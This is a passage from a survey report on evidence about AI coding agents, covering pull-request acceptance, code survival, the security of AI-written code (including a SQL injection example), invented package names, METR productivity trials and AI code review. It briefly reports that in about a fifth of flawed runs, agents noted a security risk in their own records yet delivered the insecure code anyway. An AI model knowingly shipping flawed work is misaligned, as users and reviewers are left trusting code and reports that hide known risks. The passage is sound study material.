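Agents mostly do worse than people in these comparisons. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises work on AIDev showing that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones. The most careful comparison, in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of human-written ones. Both sets came from the same developers and projects, so the gap can't be explained by weaker programmers using AI more.

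Differences in the tasks could still explain the gap in merge rates. Suppose maintainers merge 95% of documentation changes and 75% of new features, whoever writes them. If 60% of a developer's pull requests written with Claude are features and the rest are documentation, 83% of them would be merged. If only 20% of the pull requests she writes herself are features, 91% of those would be merged. These figures almost exactly match the observed rates, with no difference in quality. Nobody has shown that the developers divided their work this way, but the overall rates don't rule it out.

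The reasons for rejection also suggest caution in treating rejected pull requests as evidence of poor code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* examined 92 rejected pull requests and traced only about four (4.4%) of the rejections to a poor approach or poor code. More often the project had moved on or the pull request was too complex. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that other researchers who sorted rejected pull requests by hand mainly found that reviewers had abandoned them, that they duplicated other work, or that they failed to build or pass the tests. Another team found that faulty behaviour was the main reason where reviewers had left comments, but that projects closed most rejected pull requests without any comment on the code, so the reason in those cases is largely guesswork.

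A rejected pull request may contain good code, for example when it duplicates existing work. Such rejections still matter for whether AI can replace engineers, because they waste reviewers' time however well the agent wrote the code. Larger changes also fare worse, which is a problem for tools whose main advantage is that they can write a lot of code.

The evidence on how quickly people review AI-written code is mixed. Google's reviewers spent more effort on it. Harding found that colleagues spent 3.1 times as long reviewing the work of regular AI users as that of non-users, but the difference in output was even larger, so each piece of work got less review time. On GitHub, where a quick merge can be a formality, no human commented on 1,249 of the 11,048 pull requests in popular projects.

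### How long merged code lasts

*Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 merged lines that agents and people had added to 215 projects in AIDev, comparing the two within each project. Developers did not change agents' code any sooner than human code, whereas GitClear's churn figures suggest that AI code is soon rewritten.

Studies of this kind use a hazard ratio, which compares how likely two groups of lines are to change at any given moment, counting only the lines that nobody has changed yet. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.2 means that agents' lines are 20% more likely to change at any given moment. The ratio for Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, was 0.95, too close to 1 to count as a difference.

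Other studies have reached different results. One found that human lines lasted longer than those of every agent it studied, over periods of up to three weeks. Another found no significant difference in how long lines lasted, but agents' code needed more changes to fix bugs. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) investigated why the results differed. They analysed the lines from the earlier survival study, including copied libraries and automatically generated files, in 88 different ways.

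Rahman and colleagues found that the apparent difference between Devin's code and human code depends largely on whether lines are treated as independent. If a team deletes a folder with 5,000 lines of Devin's code, it has made one decision, but a study that treats lines as independent counts 5,000 separate signs that Devin's code doesn't last. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines this way, 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects showed developers changing Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to be changed or kept together, only three did, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random. None of the analyses within the same project showed a difference.

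For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot in this sample, the result hardly depended on the method. Their code lasted longer than human code in more of the analyses than chance would explain. Rahman and colleagues also found that the apparent need for more corrective changes depends on how researchers identify corrections. Keyword rules, which look for words such as "fix" in commit messages, agreed with human readers much less often than AI models did.

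This is the best evidence that AI code in real projects holds up about as well as human code, but code can last without being good. Developers may leave code alone because it works, because it does something unimportant, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. The evidence also covers only code that maintainers had accepted, and a reviewer may have corrected it first. People made most of the later changes to agents' code.

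All of these comparisons are limited by the age of the models they cover. In *Will It Survive?*, among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, developers changed agents' code, even Devin's, later than human code. Better models could explain that, but developers were also learning which jobs to give them. Tufano and colleagues' commits end in October 2025, Mao and colleagues' files end in December 2025, and even Google's records end before the release of the models that now lead the benchmarks. It takes months to find out whether code lasts, so a similar study of those models' code will have to wait until well into 2027.

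## Is AI-written code less secure?

Most comparisons of AI-written and human-written code cover faults that a reader or a test can notice. Security flaws are harder to spot because a program that has them usually works normally until somebody attacks it.

### Why tests miss security flaws

Suppose customers of the accounting program can type an invoice number to look up one of their own invoices. The invoices sit in a database, and the program fetches them with a query in SQL, the usual language for databases. An agent might write this in Python:

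```python
query = f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE owner = {user_id} AND number = '{number}'"
db.execute(query)
```

This code pastes whatever the customer typed into the query. If she types `1042`, she gets her invoice. If she types `' OR '1'='1`, the query ends in `number = '' OR '1'='1'`. That last condition is always true, so the database returns every customer's invoices. Programmers call this SQL injection. The usual correction sends the query and the values separately, so that the database never treats the customer's text as part of the command:

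```python
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE owner = ? AND number = ?"
db.execute(query, (user_id, number))
```

Both versions pass a test that requests invoice 1042 and checks the result. Only a test with a hostile input would distinguish them, and somebody has to think of writing one.

Careless security fixes can also break working code. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a model writes a function that stores users' values in the header of a web response, the lines of settings sent ahead of a page. In all five attempts, the model Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote a function that worked but accepted line breaks, so an attacker could add header lines. When the model also received descriptions of relevant weaknesses, it blocked the line breaks, but four of the five new versions rejected legitimate values, such as a list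 of preferred languages. Benchmarks therefore need to grade function and security together, because code can resist attacks and still fail to do its job.

### Benchmarks that attack the code

BaxBench, a benchmark released in 2025, tests whether AI-written programs work and then attacks them to see whether they are secure. Models write the server side of 28 web applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced working code on 62% of the tasks. On average across the models, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

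Its main successor so far covers larger jobs and newer models. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts from 150 real flaws, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts based on flaws in their own companies' Java code. The researchers deleted the flawed code and had agents write it again from a specification that describes what the code must do and never mentions security. They did this three times for each flaw, removing single functions, then whole files, then a larger part of the project (about 4,100 lines on average). Hidden tests check that the new code works, and others replay an attack on the running program. Each attack must succeed against the original flawed code and fail against the repaired code, which shows that the test detects the flaw itself.

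The six agents wrote working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks with code that both worked and resisted the attack, at 25.1%. The other five scored between 16.4% and 24.7%. Wu and colleagues then reran four of the models with one extra sentence in each task, asking for code that was also secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works | Works and resists attack | Works and resists attack, with the reminder |
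|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, the reminder added 16 to 22 points and hardly affected whether the code worked. So the models could often write the safe version but had not done so without being asked. Even with the reminder, more than half the tasks ended in code that was broken or open to attack.

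In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports uploaded files in YAML, a text format for data. It wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it used the YAML library's default loader, which creates any program object that an uploaded file specifies, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed.

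Wu and colleagues found that agents did best when security depended on careful coding, such as checking that data fits in the memory set aside for it. They succeeded on 34.3% of those attempts. They did worst when security depended on a rule missing from the specification. Their code was both working and secure on 0.7% of attempts when it had to withhold private information, and on 2.4% when it had to refuse to contact certain internal addresses. The reminder made little difference in either case.

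Models can score much higher on short, familiar problems. CWEval has 119 tasks that take about ten lines of code each. Al Mamun and Uddin report that Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a security-focused prompt wrote working, secure code on about 87% of them. Their own system, which looks up likely weaknesses and writes tests for them before writing any code, reached 92.1% with the same model. The gap between 87% and 25% is probably due mostly to the tasks, since Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult flaws in large projects. Current models rarely make textbook mistakes in a ten-line function, but that is weak evidence of how secure their code would be in a service with thousands of lines.

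There are two reasons to be cautious about the lower figure. Most of the people who built the benchmark work at Alibaba. They used Alibaba's Qwen model to write the tests and also tested it, although it ranked in the middle. They also did not test the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Flaws in applications already online

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined publicly accessible web applications for security flaws. The researchers searched GitHub for projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from plain-language descriptions. They kept the 9,041 projects in which AI was credited with the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Of these, 984 were web applications with a working public address, and the researchers audited a random sample of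 200.

Two AI tools, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 possible flaws. An AI agent discarded those it could not confirm, and two of the researchers checked the rest against the code and the live site. They accepted 1,186 flaws, rated two thirds of them high or critical, and found at least one in 182 of the 200 applications (91%).

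More than half of the flaws (55.5%) broke a safety rule that nobody had stated, much like the worst category in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Others came from unfinished work. One application's login code contains a note to add password checking later, and for now it logs in anyone who enters a known email address. In another application, an agent added a key check to new parts of the program but left 11 older entry points open.

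Many people who use these tools have little programming experience, but Deng and colleagues did not establish who built each application. They also sampled only projects with public code. Their 91% figure is good evidence about small applications that AI built almost alone, but weak evidence about companies where engineers review each change.

They also recreated the circumstances of 70 of the flaws and ran newer agents on the same tasks, 1,680 times in all. With a short, ordinary request, GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-sized model, reintroduced the flaw in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%, and security instructions in the harness cut it to 11.9%. A longer, more technical request raised it to 45.7%, apparently because agents followed the details literally. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than Terra. In about a fifth of the runs that reintroduced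 a flaw, the agent noted the risk in its own record but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment.

### Tracing published flaws to AI

Georgia Tech researchers count AI-written flaws in software generally. Their program, described in *Bad Vibes*, scans public databases of security flaws, finds the change that fixed each one, and traces the code's history back to the commit that introduced the flaw. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, the flaw counts as AI-written. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 such cases among 46,831 advisories published between May 2025 and late March 2026. One flaw let people make themselves administrators of a video program without logging in. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities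 in AI-Generated Code* (2026).

Only about 11,200 of the advisories (24%) came with a fix to trace, so the 78 are 0.7% of the cases the researchers could examine. That share is a minimum, since much AI-written code carries no signature. It also doesn't measure how risky AI code is per line, which would require knowing how much AI-written code the scanned projects contain. Published flaws are often in code that is years old, and the rise since January could come from more AI-written code, more signatures or worse code.

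### Package names that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can learn which names models tend to invent, publish malicious code under one of them, and wait for a developer or agent to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

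In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models from late 2025 and early 2026 about 40,000 programming questions each and checked every package they named against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were invented. In a 2024 study that used the same questions, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%, so commercial models have improved little. The five models had 104 invented names in common, and over half of those were one character away from a real package's name.

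Few attackers seem to have taken advantage so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of the 104 shared names was accidentally public for those six months, but only one of them was registered, about the same rate as the rest. But the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware. The models answered without tools, and an agent that searches the registry before choosing a package should make fewer of these mistakes.

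### What would a fair human baseline be?

These figures show that AI writes a lot of insecure code, but most come without a comparable figure for people. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, for example, is built entirely from flaws that reached real software, so the original code would score 0% on its security tests. An agent that scores 25% has beaten the original developers only on tasks they got wrong, so the score isn't a fair comparison between agents and people. The original flaws can also lower the agents' scores. Security experts who examined failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the existing code from memory, including the flaw.

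Deng and colleagues report industry-wide figures beside their own. Faulty access control, for example, affected 64% of the applications they studied and 3.7% of those in the industry data. They warn against comparing the two directly, because the industry figures come from different kinds of software and different detection methods.

A fair test would give engineers and agents the same specification, with no mention of security, and attack the results in the same way. Early studies of AI assistants came fairly close. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, an experiment by Dan Boneh's team at Stanford, people with an assistant built on a 2022 OpenAI model wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to think their code was secure. Another early study found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in risky situations were vulnerable,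 but it had no human comparison group. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes the early user studies as partly conflicting. The assistants in these early studies suggested short pieces of code, and their models are long obsolete.

Newer evidence comes from people's ordinary work with agents. *SWE-chat* (2026) ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on projects before and after each commit. Commits left almost entirely to AI added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for those people and AI wrote together and 0.12 for those people wrote alone. A warning is not a proven flaw, and people may give AI different tasks from the ones they do themselves. Still, the rate for shared commits was close to the rate for people working alone, which suggests that how people use the tools matters at least as much as the tools themselves.

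Some evidence favors AI-written code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined more than 60 million bug-fixing commits and found that the previous change to the same file was AI-written less often than AI's share of commits would predict. Developers also undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, though they undid those of another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. These figures cover bugs in general. Developers quickly fix a broken export button because users complain, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years and never be counted.

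The right comparison also depends on what the AI-written code replaces. At a bank, it replaces code written by a professional and reviewed by her colleagues, and there is little evidence that supervised AI does worse. A shop owner who builds a booking site with Lovable might otherwise have used a paper diary, which can't be hacked over the internet. Even if AI code is as safe per line as human code, a team that uses AI to write twice as much code has twice as many flaws to find.

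### AI as a finder of flaws

AI can also find flaws in code. In October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. The flaws let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in, and about 70% of websites use the PHP programming language, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. Code written by the same model resisted attack on only a quarter of Wu and colleagues' tasks. The fixes covered versions back to PHP 8.2, released in 2022, so people probably wrote the flawed code, and many careful readers had missed it.

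Deng and colleagues' audit gives a better idea of how reliable such searches are, because they checked the results. Of the 2,125 possible flaws that their AI auditors reported, 56% were real. Two outside researchers who examined 20 of the applications without seeing the reports found nothing that the AI auditors had missed. The system also found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice site. The audit used about 14 million tokens and 40 minutes of computing per application, which most businesses could afford.

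People who don't take that care have flooded maintainers with false reports. cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its reward scheme for reported flaws in January 2026, after AI-written submissions had reduced the share of valid reports to about 5%, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). Constantin's *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog traced 55 official flaw records to one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them.

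Whether such searches offset the risk in AI-written code depends partly on who does the checking. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped, reducing the share of runs in which the flaw returned from 25.7% to 23.8%. Using a different model is more promising, because models differ in what they overlook. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 44% of the tasks were secured by at least one of six models, while the best single model secured 25.1%. But none secured the other 56%, and a reviewer that doesn't know which data must stay private will probably miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. Finding a flaw in finished code may be easier than avoiding it, though, so a reviewer might still catch flaws in some of those tasks.

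Attackers can run the same searches. Georgia Tech's researchers note that models repeat their mistakes, so someone who finds a faulty pattern in one project can look for it in thousands of others. Defenders can check code before release, but a repair helps only once it is installed. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A company with security staff can audit every change and install repairs within hours, but the owner of a small application first has to know that an audit is needed. Of the 200 small applications that Deng and colleagues examined, 182 were online with flaws that an AI audit could find.

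## Do engineers and teams deliver more when they use AI?

Companies that pay for AI tools want their engineers to get more done, but that is hard to measure. In GitClear's records, regular AI users produced about four times as much as non-users, but most of that gap came from differences between the people in the two groups. Randomised controlled trials avoid this problem by choosing at random which people or tasks use AI. METR has run two such trials with software developers.

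### METR's early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers do 246 tasks in open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, most of them two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their working time, including any corrections after review, and most recorded their screens.

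The main improvement on earlier work was defining the tasks before random assignment. Field studies had reported gains of 14–51%, but they counted lines, commits or pull requests, and AI can raise all of these by making code wordier or splitting a job into smaller pieces. A laboratory experiment had found a 56% speed-up, but its task was to write a very basic web server, which probably resembles a lot of code in the model's training data.

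Developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks when they could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%, although Becker and colleagues had offered them up to $50 for an accurate answer.

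Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other nine. They also warned against generalizing the result to other kinds of work or later models. The trial was small, its participants were all experts on their own code, and its tools are long out of date. It is still the best evidence that developers can be badly wrong about their own speed.

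### Why slower work felt faster

Domenic, one of the 16, has described his part in the trial. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript. He did 19 tasks over about a month of weekends and was allowed to use AI on nine of them.

He lost most of that time correcting the agent. When he asked for a batch of new tests, it didn't follow conventions it could have copied from neighbouring files, such as putting a link to the issue at the top of each test. After he refined his instructions, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then go so badly wrong that he had to start a new session. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numeric constant that isn't in the official web standard, apparently because older parts of the standard have similar constants.

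He still found some of the AI tasks more engaging, particularly the repetitive ones, because getting the agent to do everything with as little help as possible was like a game. He doesn't think it was faster. Being more engaged probably helps explain the mistaken estimates, since people may not notice how long they spend on something absorbing.

Critics often blame the trial's result on inexperience, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Domenic had hardly used agents either, but he thinks they are easy to learn and that his lack of practice mattered little. He thinks the project's size and how well he already knew it mattered more. He also expects the real gains to come from running many agents at once. In the trial he worked on one task at a time, so if an agent took half an hour to find the right tests, he mostly lost that half hour.

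### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
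| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both confidence intervals include zero. Posts on social media soon claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity gain. Bowley (2026) objects in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR made no such claim. The 18% estimate is based on ten people, and METR describes its data as an unreliable signal of the effect of AI.

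The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do about half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too.

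Developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial probably understates the time saved. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the other six. With AI she needs eight hours instead of ten, a saving of 20%. If she holds back two of the four, the trial covers eight tasks, which take seven hours with AI instead of eight, a saving of 12.5%. If she holds back all four, the trial shows no saving.

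METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but leaving out a few tasks can still change the result a lot if AI helps enough with them. Suppose the new developers held back a tenth of their work, measured by the hours it would take by hand, and AI would have cut the time for that tenth by 90%, as in the example of two hours instead of 20. Their overall saving would then be about 13% instead of 4%. The 90% is a developer's own guess, though, and the first trial showed that such guesses can be very unreliable.

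Agents that run in parallel cause a different problem, because it is no longer clear what to time. Say a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions, the agent works for 40 minutes, and she spends ten minutes checking the result. Each task still takes an hour, so timing each one shows no saving. But if she starts a second task while the first agent is working, she finishes both in 70 minutes instead of two hours, which saves about 42%. If she reports only the 20 minutes of attention she gave each task, the saving looks like 67%. Some of the developers told METR that this made their time hard to report.

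The trial's other faults are smaller or could bias the result in either direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so the times compared were not always for work of the same quality.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and supports the idea that the missing tasks matter. It estimates a 6% speed-up over the whole sample, but 12% on the tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. So developers had some ability to predict where AI would help, and a trial that lost many such tasks would underestimate the speed-up. But 12% is still well below what enthusiasts' claims would suggest. The developer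 who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%, but that is the largest of several dozen estimates, so part of it may be luck.

METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering other experimental designs. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, which would stop developers from holding any back but make the work less realistic. They could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The choice of tasks would then matter less, but even more people would refuse to join. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade some of them to work without AI for a week.

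### What workers report about themselves

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the work was about 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

AI could plausibly increase engineers' speed more than the value of what they produce. An engineer may build a dashboard that few people will open because AI lets her do it in a third of the time, and it may add very little to what her company can sell. The one-off scripts in Anthropic's figures may be similar. Such work is worth something, but less than the hours it would once have taken.

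The threefold figure is probably too high. In the first trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, believing that tasks took 80% as long with AI when they actually took 119% as long. If the people in the survey were wrong by the same factor, they were working twice as fast. The error need not be the same with better tools and different people, and it may have shrunk as people gained experience. Even so, self-reported speedups are weak evidence on their own, including those from companies' internal surveys.

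### More changes and more failures

Trials like METR's measure how long one person takes to finish one task, which doesn't show whether a team delivers more software. Most of the evidence on teams comes from surveys and from companies that sell tools to developers.

The best-known survey is by DORA, a research programme at Google that studies how teams release software. It measures throughput (how much a team releases and how quickly) separately from stability (how rarely a release breaks something). In 2024, teams that used more AI had lower throughput and less stable releases. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which drew on nearly 5,000 respondents, found that such teams now had higher throughput, but their releases remained less stable. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that the link between AI use and time spent on valuable work also changed from negative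 to positive.

DORA compares people who report more AI use with otherwise similar people who report less. It can adjust only for traits the survey asked about. For example, an ambitious manager may lead a team both to adopt AI and to rush its releases. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in reporting the favorable result on throughput but not the unfavorable one on stability.

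DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment from AI seems to repeat the pattern. According to 7ynk3r (2026), in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, the report links AI adoption to faster work, but also to a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in incidents per month. If incidents per pull request had more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by only 60% in the same teams, those teams would be merging less than half as many pull requests as before, which contradicts the gain in throughput. The two figures may come from different samples, or be averages of each team's percentage change, which needn't multiply together.

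The report's financial model is more modest, with the change failure rate (the share of releases that cause a problem in production) rising from 5% to 6%. A team that makes 100 changes a month would have had five failures. If AI lets it make a third more changes and 6% of them fail, it has eight failures, a 60% rise that is much like the monthly figure. It also has about 125 successful changes instead of 95. The team comes out ahead unless each extra failure outweighs about ten successful changes. A spelling mistake on a settings page wouldn't, but a failure that shows customers one another's invoices easily could.

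Telemetry, the data that companies' systems record automatically, doesn't rely on people's memories. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that, in the firm's customer data, developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but delivery by the organisation as a whole stayed flat. Faros AI sells software that tracks engineering work, so it gains if managers worry about this gap.

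If individuals' pull requests nearly doubled while their tasks rose by a fifth, each task now involves about 64% more pull requests. Smaller pull requests can be good because they are easier to check. But a company that measured productivity by merged pull requests would credit AI with nearly five times the gain it would see from counting tasks. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance.

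CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code, examined more than 28 million runs of such checks by thousands of teams. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, report that average throughput rose by 59%, with almost all of the increase among the top teams. An average like that can be a poor guide to the typical team. If ten teams each ran ten checks a day, and one of them went up to 69 while the other nine stayed the same, the average would rise by 59%. CircleCI's figures are less lopsided, but the top teams raise the average in the same way.

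CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) also reports that teams are writing far more code while fewer changes reach production. This can happen if much of the extra code stays in drafts that nobody releases. CircleCI blames slow checking, trouble combining changes, and slow recovery from failures, which are the problems its product addresses. Its figures don't show that AI caused the top teams' gains, since those teams may have been improving quickly anyway.

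All these sources have a commercial interest or rely on people's own reports, and none randomly assigned who used AI. But their results are consistent with Chen and Stratton's more careful finding that gains in coding only partly carry through to firms' output.

### Why faster coding may not speed up delivery

Under Amdahl's law, faster coding alone can save only a limited amount of time, for a team as well as for one engineer. But in a team, much of the time between a request and its release is spent waiting, and more code can make the waits longer.

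Suppose the repair to the accounting program's export button takes 40 working hours from request to release. The team spends six hours finding out what customers want and choosing a design, eight writing the code, and six on review. The last 20 hours are for final testing, when the change waits its turn to be tested alongside everyone else's. If AI halves the coding time, the total falls to 36 hours, a 10% reduction. A developer who thinks of her job as writing code would say she is twice as fast, but that is true only of the coding.

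Testing may also slow down. Suppose the team can test ten changes a week on average and used to produce eight. For changes that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to test, queueing theory gives a simple formula for the average time a change spends in the testing stage, including the wait:

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With eight changes a week, the time in testing is 1/(10 − 8), or half a week, which is the 20 hours above. If faster coding raises the number to nine, that time doubles to 1/(10 − 9), or a full week.

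| Stage | Before AI | Faster coding, 9 changes a week | Same, with testing for 12 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Coding | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Review | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Testing | 20 hours | 40 hours | 13 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 56 hours | 29 hours |

So the team delivers 12.5% more changes, but customers wait 40% longer for each one. If the team wrote 12 changes a week, it would still release at most ten, and the pile of untested changes would grow without limit. These numbers are invented, and real teams behave less randomly and might stop writing new features while the queue is long. The same arithmetic applies if reviewers are the bottleneck.

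Paying for more testing would save far more time here than a better coding tool. If the team could test 12 changes a week, the average time in testing would fall to about 13 hours, and the whole job would take 29 hours. This may be why gains are concentrated in a few teams in CircleCI's data. A team that already had fast, reliable testing can release most of what AI helps it write, while a team with slow testing mostly gets a longer queue of changes waiting to be tested.

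### Inside the AI companies

The companies that build the models should see the gains first, because they have the best tools and staff who know how to use them. OpenAI said in November that its agents could finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI still describes people as central to its work.

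Heavy use of agents is also expensive, and some researchers have spent $23,000 a day on them. If an engineer costs $1,000 a day, one who spends that much on agents has to do the work of 24 engineers for the company to break even. Trials that measure only time leave out this cost.

In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration in its AI research, even though some parts of the work were automated. That could be true even if AI saved people a lot of coding time. If all code changes used to take people equally long, and AI now made a tenth of them on its own and halved the time people spent on the rest, people would save 55% of their coding time. But AI research also depends on computing power for experiments and on choosing which experiments to run, so faster coding may just mean that more experiments wait for a free machine.

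Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. According to the article, it has also sped up the laboratory's release schedule.

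Both sources have an interest in the answer. Google's finding appears in a safety report, in a chapter on the risk that AI will speed up AI research, so a low estimate is more comfortable for the company. An executive explaining a run of new models has reason to give a high one. Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI may be keeping progress steady, in which case there would be no acceleration to find. A company can also release models more often without progressing faster, by making each improvement smaller. But a formal assessment deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, at least for the period it covers.

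## Can AI review and maintain software as well as write it?

Writing code faster doesn't help a team much if the changes wait for a reviewer, so many companies now also use AI to review code. Some people hope for a "lights-off" software factory, where agents write, check and repair programs with hardly anyone watching. For this to work, agents would have to notice mistakes, including their own, and keep changing the same program for years without making it unworkable.

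### What an AI reviewer does

An AI reviewer usually starts when somebody opens a pull request. It receives the title, the description and the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. The simplest reviewers pass only this text to a model. A review agent also has a copy of the repository, so it can open other files, find the places that call a changed function, and run the program. The reviewer returns a list of comments, often ranked by severity, and the author of the change decides what to do about them.

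A reviewer of the repair to the accounting program's export button might usefully point out that the new code never checks whether an invoice belongs to the customer asking for it. Suggesting a clearer variable name would be less useful.

Researchers score reviewers by recall, the share of bugs a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of its comments that identify a bug. If a pull request has four bugs and a reviewer leaves ten comments, three of which identify different bugs, recall is 75% and precision is 30%. Low precision wastes the author's time, and people soon stop reading the comments. A reviewer can raise its recall by commenting on everything, so some benchmarks count only its top five comments.

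Calculating either figure exactly would take a complete list of the bugs, which nobody has. Benchmarks use only the bugs that people found, so a comment about a real bug that nobody noticed counts as a false alarm. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by taking 20 projects as they stood at the start of 2025, collecting 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, and having agents search the old code. No more than 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug on the list, but a panel of AI judges, which mostly agreed with a human grader, accepted about 85% of the findings as real bugs.

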